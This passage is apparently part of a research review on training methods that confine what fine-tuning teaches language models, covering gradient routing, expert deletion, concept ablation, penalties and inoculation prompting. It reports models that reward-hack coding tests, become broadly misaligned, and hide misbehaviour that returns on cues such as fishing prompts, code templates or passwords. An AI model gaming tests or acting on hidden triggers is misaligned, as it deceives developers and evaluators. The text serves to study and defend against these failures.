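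In the hate speech setup, safety training made the model refuse the inoculation prompt, and prompting again failed, while the adapters worked. Gemma had no instruction training and followed system prompts unreliably. An adapter trained directly on sycophantic conversations would have learned both to follow instructions and to flatter, so the researchers first trained a temporary addition for following instructions and kept it attached while they trained the adapter. The three adapters were the only methods that reduced Gemma's sycophancy, and the reduction was partial. Across the three cases, steering worked in two, and CAFT did slightly better than prompting.

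An adapter therefore requires data that show the trait in isolation, rather than a prompt that elicits it. Such data are easy to generate for capitals or a cipher. If the trait nearly always comes with others, as sycophancy came with following instructions in Gemma, the trainer first has to separate them in the adapter's own training data or train an extra addition to absorb the other traits.

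## Restricting what an update can change

An inoculation adapter must be trained on the unwanted trait before the main training begins. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a removable part of the network during the main training. The trainer labels examples that show the unwanted property, lets them change only a small set of weights, and deletes those weights at the end. Other methods restrict learning without deleting weights, by preventing training from using certain concepts or by penalizing the model for departing from its original behavior.

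### A removable part for unwanted text

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking. In every layer, they set aside a few attention heads and feed-forward units for the unwanted text. Each class of training example then has its own rule.

| Example | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
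| Labeled unwanted | All | Only the dedicated ones |
| Labeled wanted | All but the dedicated ones | All but the dedicated ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

For an unwanted example, the trainer computes the gradient for the whole network as usual, then sets it to zero everywhere outside the dedicated weights. Wanted examples train the rest of the network to work without the dedicated weights, because the trainer later sets those weights to zero. Cloud and colleagues' original version blocked gradients at the activations, which disturbed the training of the other weights more and still let some unwanted information into them.

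Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on short stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as unwanted. In each layer, they dedicated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units to Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabeled to imitate a classifier that misses part of the unwanted text. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the finished model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never seen any. A model trained on filtered data, which still contained the missed 1%, predicted Spanish much better. But masking also made the model somewhat worse at English, which it predicted about as well as the filtered model had 80% of the way through training.

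To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights, the researchers calculated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to train on to predict Spanish equally well. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, an ordinary model would have needed 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was 0.7% of the missed text. A filter has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

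Labeling errors do little harm, probably because the dedicated weights soon become the part of the network that handles Spanish. Unlabeled Spanish text then changes mostly those weights, even though it could change any weight in the network. In a trained model, the dedicated weights did receive much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. But the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

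In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Their labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and articles on other subjects could also contain some biology. They compared masking with two filters, one that removed only the biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of performance on other subjects, the masked model predicted biology worse than either filtered model. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%, measured in computation.

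The researchers then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 350 steps after masking, 350 after the stricter filter and 325 after the weaker one, but only 50 after RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject. Masking therefore seems to have kept most of the biology out of the remaining weights, whereas RMU mainly suppressed it. However, these models were very small, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text rather than how well they answered questions.

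A trainer can also give each of several subjects its own weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a removable module for each restricted subject, so a developer can choose which subjects to make available. This single model approximated five models trained separately on filtered data.

### Routing after pretraining

These methods work while a model first learns a subject, so they can't help with a model that already knows it. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, presented a version for existing mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts:

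1. In each layer, the trainer finds the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in excess of general text. The trainer adds copies of them as new experts and scales down the originals.
2. The model trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts. General text changes only the original experts, with the new ones switched off. Both kinds of text train the router, and extra loss terms steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them.
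3. The trainer deletes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU on the remaining network.

On WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, the original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2%. After the procedure, the full model scored 80.8%, and the reduced model, which lacks the new experts, scored 32.4%. Guessing would give 25%. On the MMLU exam questions, the original model scored 82.4% and the reduced model 77.2%, with much of the loss in biology and health. A developer could therefore give the full model to authorized researchers and release the reduced model to the public.

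The final cleanup can have a larger effect than the deletion. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether ordinary fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. After 250 million tokens of general instruction data, Qwen's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. But they fine-tuned the REX model with the new experts attached and then deleted them, which also removed whatever those experts had relearned. This test is realistic for a developer who keeps the full model. Someone who downloads the public version would have to fine-tune it without those experts, and might restore more of the knowledge.

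Routing can also be applied to behavior. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, froze a trained model and added two sets of feed-forward units to each layer, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, examples that a monitor flagged as reward hacking changed only the set to be deleted, while all other examples changed both sets. The method greatly reduced reward hacking, including kinds the monitor could not detect, whereas penalizing flagged answers taught models to hack in undetected ways.

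The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking, but only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model never did. With the same prompt, a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks, and a model with the same added units but no routing cheated on about 80%. The benefit was unclear without the prompt, because even the model without routing then cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. That model also solved more tasks correctly than the one with routing. These figures come from one training run per method and only 99 tasks.

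Ward and colleagues point out that routing can also remove useful skills. Unflagged examples change both sets of added units, so the model may learn part of the task in the set the trainer later deletes.

### Two properties of the same tokens

Routing sorts examples or tokens, so it can't separate two properties of the same token. If the trainer in the running example labels the answers as unwanted, both traits go into the removable weights, and deleting those weights removes both. If the trainer leaves the answers unlabeled, the model can learn both traits in the weights it keeps. Labeling individual tokens doesn't help, for the same reason a token filter doesn't.

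A trainer who also has Spanish answers in ordinary lower case could let those update only the removable weights. If these weights supplied the Spanish, the capitalized Spanish answers would mainly teach the rest of the network to use capitals. Ward and colleagues similarly describe their method as an inoculation adapter that learns during the main training. But this approach again requires data that show the unwanted trait without the desired one, and deleting the weights that handle Spanish could damage the model's ability to translate the language.

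A trainer who has only capitalized Spanish answers needs another way to specify the unwanted property. One option is to use the model's own representation of that property, if the model represents language and case in different directions.

### Training without access to a concept

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions that represent unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. To find these directions, researchers first collect activations on the training data, or on a fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts. They then produce candidate directions with either principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or a sparse autoencoder. They read the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and decide which candidates represent unwanted concepts. They remove the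 chosen directions from the residual stream at every step of fine-tuning, but not when the model runs afterward.

As when Nadaf removed a persona subspace during training, the later layers receive

h − VVᵀh

instead of the activation h, where the columns of V are the removed directions. This also changes what the earlier layers learn. If e is the error signal that the later layers send back, the earlier layers receive only

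e − VVᵀe

which has no component along the removed directions. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 2), and the first represents the unwanted concept. The later layers receive (0, 2), and would receive the same if the first number were 30. Changing the first number can't reduce the loss, so the gradient gives the earlier layers no reason to change it.

Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Some of the directions they removed were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. The fine-tuned models still wrote insecure code but were about ten times less misaligned than models given ordinary fine-tuning. With principal components, which worked best here, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral Small 24B.

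Weaker learning can't explain this reduction, because models trained on fewer examples of insecure code were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. Removing random directions, or the largest ones, reduced misalignment less than removing those the researchers had chosen by interpretation. In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, perhaps because reckless advice depends more on a reckless character than insecure code does.

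CAFT also worked on tasks in which two cues always agreed in training. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, which in every training example also matched the gender associated with a profession. In others, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sports and grammar, and the model had to learn to ignore one. The researchers then reversed the correlation in the test data. Ordinary fine-tuning usually led models to rely on the wrong cue, with accuracy close to 0% in some cases. CAFT raised it to nearly 100% in some of these, and here the sparse autoencoder worked better than principal components.

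In these tasks, as in the running example, the training data did not determine which cue to use. The researchers supplied the missing information by choosing which concepts to remove. They didn't need examples of the behavior they wanted on the test prompts. This could be useful when a developer can't observe the unwanted behavior, for example because a model behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

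The method depends on finding a direction for the unwanted concept that doesn't also represent the desired one. It failed on a task that required distinguishing questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers could not isolate features for such closely related concepts. Choosing the directions also takes a lot of manual work, and an automated version was less accurate. Even removing the concept perfectly prevents only one unwanted way of generalizing, and the model may learn another.

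CAFT also prevents the model from using the concept during training even where it might be helpful. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that changes the weight gradients instead of the activations. It finds the direction from the LoRA update, without labels, and removes the correlation that fine-tuning would add. The model can still use what it learned about the concept in pretraining. But like unsupervised disentanglement, the method has to rely on assumptions about the data, in this case to decide which correlation is unwanted.

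### Keeping outputs close to the original model's

A trainer who can't find the unwanted concept inside the model can still restrict how much its outputs change. A KL penalty does this on a chosen set of prompts. The trainer minimizes

task loss + β · KL(p_new ‖ p_original)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the KL term compares the two models' token probabilities on those prompts.

Azarbal and colleagues compared this penalty with other ways to use a small set of examples of good behavior. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and tried to confine the bad behavior to medicine, using about 300 good examples. Adding these examples to the training data did not improve the model's behavior on general questions. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty on the same examples was one of the two methods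 with the best trade-off. It may work better than ordinary training because it keeps all of the model's token probabilities close to their original values, while ordinary training teaches the particular answers in the examples, which another source wrote.

In the experiment with greatest-common-divisor problems, the best result came from a method that changes the gradient directly. If g is the gradient on the math problems and a is the gradient on the examples of good behavior, the trainer replaces g with

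g − (g · a / ‖a‖²) a

This removes the part of the update that would change the loss on the good examples. For instance, if g is (3, 1) and a is (1, 0), only (0, 1) remains. To a first approximation, a small step in the remaining direction leaves that loss unchanged. However, the results varied widely between the six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

The choice of protected examples also mattered. The examples in these experiments showed an assistant correcting a user who had named the wrong capital city. When Azarbal and colleagues tried examples on other subjects, only those about common divisors kept the model from confirming wrong answers about common divisors.

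In the running example, a KL penalty on general conversations would keep the model's answers close to ordinary English. It would discourage capitals as well as Spanish, because it penalizes any change in those answers. This is probably why the penalty did poorly in the nine setups of Riché and colleagues, who applied it to neutral data.

A trainer can also apply the penalty to the fine-tuning data itself, but the penalty then opposes what the model would learn from that data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* and found that the penalty prevented emergent misalignment but also kept models from learning the narrow bad behavior. It also interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required behavior very different from the original model's. Their best method overall was to add general examples of good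 answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did.

### Penalizing movement towards one trait

A penalty can leave more room for useful learning if it measures only change towards the unwanted trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested such a penalty in September 2026 on traits hidden in lists of numbers. They first recorded the log-probabilities that the original model gave to a fixed set of answers. They then calculated weights w for these answers that distinguish the model under a prompt that induces the trait from the same model under neutral prompts. During fine-tuning, the drift towards the trait is

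d = w · (ℓ_now − ℓ_before)

where each ℓ is the list of log-probabilities. The penalty is

λ · [max(0, d − τ)² + max(0, −τ − d)²]

It is zero while d stays between −τ and τ, a range based on the normal variation in the measurement. Within this range the model trains as usual and can change in any way that doesn't affect d.

In the main test, a prompt made the teacher model misaligned. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and a student copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on them. The table compares the new penalty with KL penalties of increasing strength. Task accuracy measures how well the student learned to continue the lists.

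| Training | Misaligned responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| Trait-direction penalty | 6.5% | 99.9% |
| KL, β = 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, β = 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, β = 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

The trait-direction penalty greatly reduced misalignment without lowering task accuracy. Reaching a similar or lower misalignment rate with the KL penalty reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The 6.5% figure is an average of three runs that varied considerably (standard deviation 5.3 points), so its exact value is uncertain.

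The penalty also reduced animal preferences in Qwen. For example, students named whales 0.3% of the time, down from 48.1%, and owls 1.7% of the time, down from 30.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference for owls fell from 17.8% to 0.6%, but task accuracy also fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments, so the loss of accuracy depends on the model.

The measured drift doesn't always match behavior. In one experiment with Gemma, a change in the training data slightly raised the preference for tigers while the measured drift fell. The trainer also has to know which trait to measure, and a long training run might produce the trait without changing d. The accuracy figures cover only continuing number lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether a desired habit, such as writing in capitals, would still spread to new kinds of prompt.

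Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, applied a similar idea to features inside the model. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice, using a sparse autoencoder at one middle layer. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made the fine-tuned model behave better when pushed the other way, and they kept 20. They then trained the original model again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

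max(0, z_new − z_original)²

where z is the feature's activity. The penalty applies only if the feature becomes more active than in the original model. For features that fall with misalignment, it works in the opposite direction.

Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 40% of general questions. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. Also freezing the layers after the penalized one reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any loss of coherence. Penalizing the features from the financial experiment also reduced misalignment from training on other data, including bad legal advice and insecure code. Across six subjects, one penalty strength reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while the models gave the bad answers they had been trained to give only about 4% less often. Penalizing random features did not have this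 effect, so the penalty did not simply weaken all learning.

In this comparison, the penalty had a better trade-off than KL, inoculation prompting and preventative steering. But a method that blocked all generalization would also score well here, as it would on other tests that treat narrow bad advice as the desired trait.

The protection also weakened over several passes through the data, and misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty and the later layers frozen. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's at every generated token eliminated the misalignment, so its cause was still present at that layer. A new search there found other features that could produce misalignment, and adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower. This suggests that training had produced misalignment through features outside the original 20.

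## Whether the unwanted property is gone or returns on a cue

A model that answers ordinary questions well may still misbehave when a prompt contains a cue from its training data. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found that this conditional misalignment can remain after each of three common treatments for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and training with an inoculation prompt. A narrow cue can trigger a broad range of bad behavior. For example, asking a model trained on insecure code to format its answer like code can make it give harmful advice or endorse extreme views.

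### Poisoned fish recipes and diluted code

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisoned. They asked the fine-tuned models the eight questions commonly used to measure emergent misalignment, along with versions that mentioned fish or the sea.

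The ordinary questions never produced a misaligned answer. But after training on recipes, 20% of which were poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal the misalignment either. The good recipes may have encouraged this outcome, because a model that poisoned every dish would fit them badly, while one that poisoned only fish dishes would fit all the data.

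The researchers also mixed the insecure code from the original experiments with ordinary, helpful conversations. Their cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The table includes two of their other experiments. In one, they fine-tuned the model on good conversations after the insecure code, and in the other, they used the version of the code that users request for a security class.

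| Training | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

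GPT-4o's uncued rate stayed below 0.4% at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Its cued rate was almost as high with 20% insecure code as with 90%, so dilution lowered the rate much less on prompts that resembled the code data than on ordinary ones. These rates are averages, and results differed between questions. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, the cued rate sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose, and the drop appeared again in repeated training runs.

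Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by changing the model's general tendencies and by adding tendencies that depend on features of the context, such as code templates. Training on ordinary conversations counteracts the general change, but those conversations contain few examples of good behavior in a code template.

Fine-tuning on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing. It left a rate of 0.41% with the cue, about ten times the rate without it but still very low. Results from more realistic training are less reassuring. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

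### Cues after inoculation

In GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-class data, the cue that triggered misalignment was a message about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only". It had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code, or on GPT-4o models trained on the security-class data. The original conclusion that a harmless reason for the code prevents misalignment therefore holds for GPT-4o but only partly for GPT-4.1.

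After training on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant.", GPT-4.1 also misbehaved under harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The original model and models trained on secure code did not misbehave under those prompts.

Another dataset contains 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all specify the same unusual answer format, which the researchers also used in their tests. When GPT-4.1 was trained on this data without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and excluded one in which inoculation failed. Without a system prompt, seven of the other nine called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training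 prompt, the rate was close to 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the model, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back.

Broader misalignment changed much less. The rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the inoculated models received the training prompt again. An inoculation prompt about a well-known person from the 20th century suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The wording of the inoculation prompt may therefore affect how many other prompts become cues.

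Similarity of wording doesn't reliably predict which prompts will be cues. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared it with similarity in the model's activations. They trained Qwen2.5 models on bad advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. They then tried many other system prompts. For each one, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered and compared them with the average from training.

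The closer the activations were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.77 for models twice that size. The correlations were weaker for similarity of the prompts' text, at 0.67 and 0.51. For models inoculated against capital letters, similarity of activations gave correlations of about 0.9, while similarity of text gave slightly negative ones. These are only correlations, from one family of models, but a developer could compare activations to choose which prompts to test.

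### Is the suppression only a change of prompt?

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke argue that part of the apparent success of inoculation does not depend on the prompt's content. Any trait in the data, including the desired one, can become conditional on a prompt that all the training examples share. Both the desired and undesired traits then appear less often when the prompt is left out at test time, so a tester who measures only the undesired trait may mistake the effect of the missing prompt for selective learning.

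Experiments in seven setups tested the idea. When the training answers were playful and in French, an irrelevant prompt partly or fully suppressed both traits, and a prompt meant to inoculate against playfulness also suppressed French. In several experiments, training under Qwen's default system prompt and testing under "You are a helpful assistant." was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. But when the training answers were in Spanish and capitalized, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more, so a fixed prompt does not always confine what a model learns.

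Riché and Warncke conclude that when inoculation works well, most of its effect is real, though they could not measure how much of it is. They think the model quickly learns to connect the undesired trait with the prompt, after which training puts little pressure on it to learn the trait more generally. This learning is selective, but the model still has the trait. A tester therefore has to distinguish three possibilities, which predict different results.

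| Test | Both traits depend on the training prompt | Only the undesired trait depends on it | The model never learned the undesired trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train another model with an irrelevant prompt | Suppresses both traits about as well | Suppresses the undesired trait less | Suppresses the undesired trait less |
| Measure the desired trait under ordinary prompts | Weak | Strong | Strong |
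| Restore the training prompt | Both traits return | The undesired trait returns | The undesired trait is no more common than in the original model under this prompt |

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports evidence from three 6.9-billion-parameter models that inoculation prompting has a real effect. Strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, so a mismatch between training and testing cannot fully explain the effect.

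Reinforcement learning experiments in *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a larger difference. Two Qwen models exploited a loophole in the tests almost every time when the prompt described it, and almost never once the researchers removed the description. The hacking therefore depended on the prompt, but it's unclear how much of the change came from inoculation, because removing the description also removed the hint about how to cheat.

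### Reducing the dependence on a prompt

One possible remedy is to vary the wording of the inoculation prompt so that the model can't rely on one exact sentence. In the experiment with playful French, thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French but only slightly increased the playfulness. In most of Riché and Warncke's other setups, the undesired trait returned too. With insecure code and reward hacking, rephrasing removed most or all of the protection against emergent misalignment. That protection may have come mainly from the mismatch, or varied prompts may inoculate less well.

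Another approach is to train a model on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt. These answers are already likely under the prompt, so the model should have less to learn. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. They discarded every answer containing a word that begins with "a", so that the rest still differed from the model's usual output. With the training prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen3-32B's. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. The method also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

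Including written reasoning in the training data also seemed to reduce misalignment, but only by about 3 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the training prompt was 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning. When Qwen3-32B wrote the answers with reasoning, but the researchers deleted it and kept only the final answers and empty markers, the rate was 6.3%. Keeping the reasoning lowered the rate to 3.1%, so most of the total drop had another cause.

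These results may help explain why inoculation has worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models reason before writing their own answers. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the training prompt, so the 75% to 90% reduction they found does not show how the models would behave with it.

### Inoculating only part of the data

In September 2026, *Don't Inoculate Everything* reported tests of stratified inoculation, which omits the inoculation prompt from clean examples, those that show only the desired trait. In each of six setups, 5% of the examples were clean. The researchers repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training and paired them with varied other prompts, so the model saw the desired trait without the undesired one in many contexts.

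In all six setups, when prompts did not ask for the undesired trait, it appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation, including on kinds of prompt that were not in the training. On average, the models also kept more of the desired trait. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the variety of prompts contributed to the result. Mistakenly treating bad examples as clean increased the undesired trait considerably, but mistakenly inoculating clean examples did little harm.

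Restoring the inoculation prompt still brought the trait back. When the researchers replaced up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones, the trait declined roughly in proportion. Testing the inoculation prompt itself is still worthwhile, because good examples strengthened misalignment under that prompt in Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment. A similar prompt not used in training also raised misalignment, to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the original model.

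Consistency training can reduce a model's response to the cue. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected inoculated models' answers without the inoculation prompt, then trained each model to give the same answers with the prompt present. Misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt also lost much of their effect.

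Training on the inoculation prompt is the most direct remedy for a cue that the trainer knows about. But the tests used only eight questions with five answers each, so they could miss rare misbehavior. The training also may not work against cues in the data that the trainer doesn't know about, such as a mention of fish.

### Cues that the developer can remove

Users can't restore a deleted inoculation adapter with a prompt, so there should be no training prompt to act as a cue. Riché and colleagues tested this in three setups where ordinary inoculation had created unexpected cues. Their system prompts negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure ("You are a surprising, mysterious assistant."), used one of its keywords harmlessly, or gave the model a role related to the training data, such as working in a sports shop.

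After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt could bring the trait back, but none did with the basic adapter. Some cues brought it back weakly with the gated adapter in one setup. Cues had a clear effect with the complementary gated adapter in two setups, though a much weaker one than after inoculation prompting. An automated auditor searched for harmful prompts in 20 long conversations with each model. On the worst prompts it found, models trained with the basic and gated adapters did not misbehave significantly more than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence because the search could have missed a cue.

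O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine token was also supposed to be unavailable to users, but ordinary English could have the same effect. The table shows misalignment in the model they trained on risky advice, in response to prompts that didn't contain the token.

| System prompt | Questions in the training subjects | Wider tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
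| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the risky advice, all four prompts produced rates of at most 2%, so the words alone were not responsible.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, had more success making a token differently. They froze the model and trained only the new token's vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the undesired trait. They then used the token alone as the inoculation prompt, added clean examples as in stratified inoculation, and deleted the token before release. For a Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice, prompting it with the English description of the trait produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after stratified inoculation with an English prompt.

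Training the token mattered. When the researchers skipped it and gave the new token the vectors of the word "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back in two of the three models. When they used random vectors instead, typing the letter "z" brought it back in Qwen. English words around the token can also become cues. This may be one reason the quarantine token leaked, since it always appeared in an English sentence.

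Even the trained token only hid the trait, which returned when the researchers put the token back. An automated search using the models' weights also found strange prompts that restored much of the trait in Gemma and some of it in OLMo. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment.

Africa and Holmes also tried the gradient routing method of Ward and colleagues, which trains the undesired trait into weights that the trainer then deletes. It left less of the undesired trait under ordinary prompts in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it could also remove much of the desired trait. After the sports training, Gemma showed the desired trait, adding historical background, in 13% of its answers with gradient routing and 89% with the new token. The basic inoculation adapter also erased the desired trait in this setting. Removing an undesired trait completely may therefore weaken the desired trait more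 than hiding the undesired one does.

### When a hidden trait is acceptable

Even with the cue present, a trait that returns after treatment is often rarer than it was without treatment. Without treatment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 20% of the time and to prompts that evoked coding 65% of the time. When the code was diluted with good conversations, the rate on coding prompts was 22% to 25%. This comparison is approximate because the coding prompts differed. Dubiński and colleagues say the treatments can be worth using if developers know their limits. The Hitler persona, however, was more common when the inoculation prompt was restored than it had been without inoculation.

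Some uses require only that the trait stay absent in normal deployment. In the running example, a model that answers in Spanish when told "You always speak in Spanish" does no harm. A developer may also want to keep a dangerous skill available to trusted users. *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a version for this purpose that links the trait to a password, which the developer can strip from other users' messages. Wrong passwords had much less effect in its tests, but Africa and Holmes later found that variants of the password could bring the behavior back.

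This defense works only if the cue is unusual. Users often mention fishing trips and ask for answers as Python strings, so a model that misbehaves on those cues will misbehave in normal deployment.

### What a fair test must include

A fair test measures both the wanted and the unwanted trait under every prompt. It compares the treated model with the original model, one fine-tuned without an added prompt, and one fine-tuned with an irrelevant prompt. The original model matters because asking any model for evil behavior may produce some. The model trained with the irrelevant prompt shows how much of the suppression comes from a change of context.

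The test prompts should include the exact training prompt, paraphrases, negations, and sentences that share only its structure or keywords. Some should also match the subject and format of the training data, because those remain after the trainer removes a prompt or adapter. A tester with access to the weights can look for more prompts that produce activations like those in training. The tester needs to test models from several training runs, because one prompt brought back the Hitler persona in 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. The tester also needs results for individual questions. If the data will later be part of a larger mixture, the test has to use a model trained on that mixture, because the good data can strengthen a cue.

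The cue is hardest to find when testers don't know what the model was trained on, because they are unlikely to think of asking about a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues recommend an automated search, which can try far more prompts than a person could, though not every possible one. Murray and colleagues used this kind of search to find odd behaviors in commercial models.
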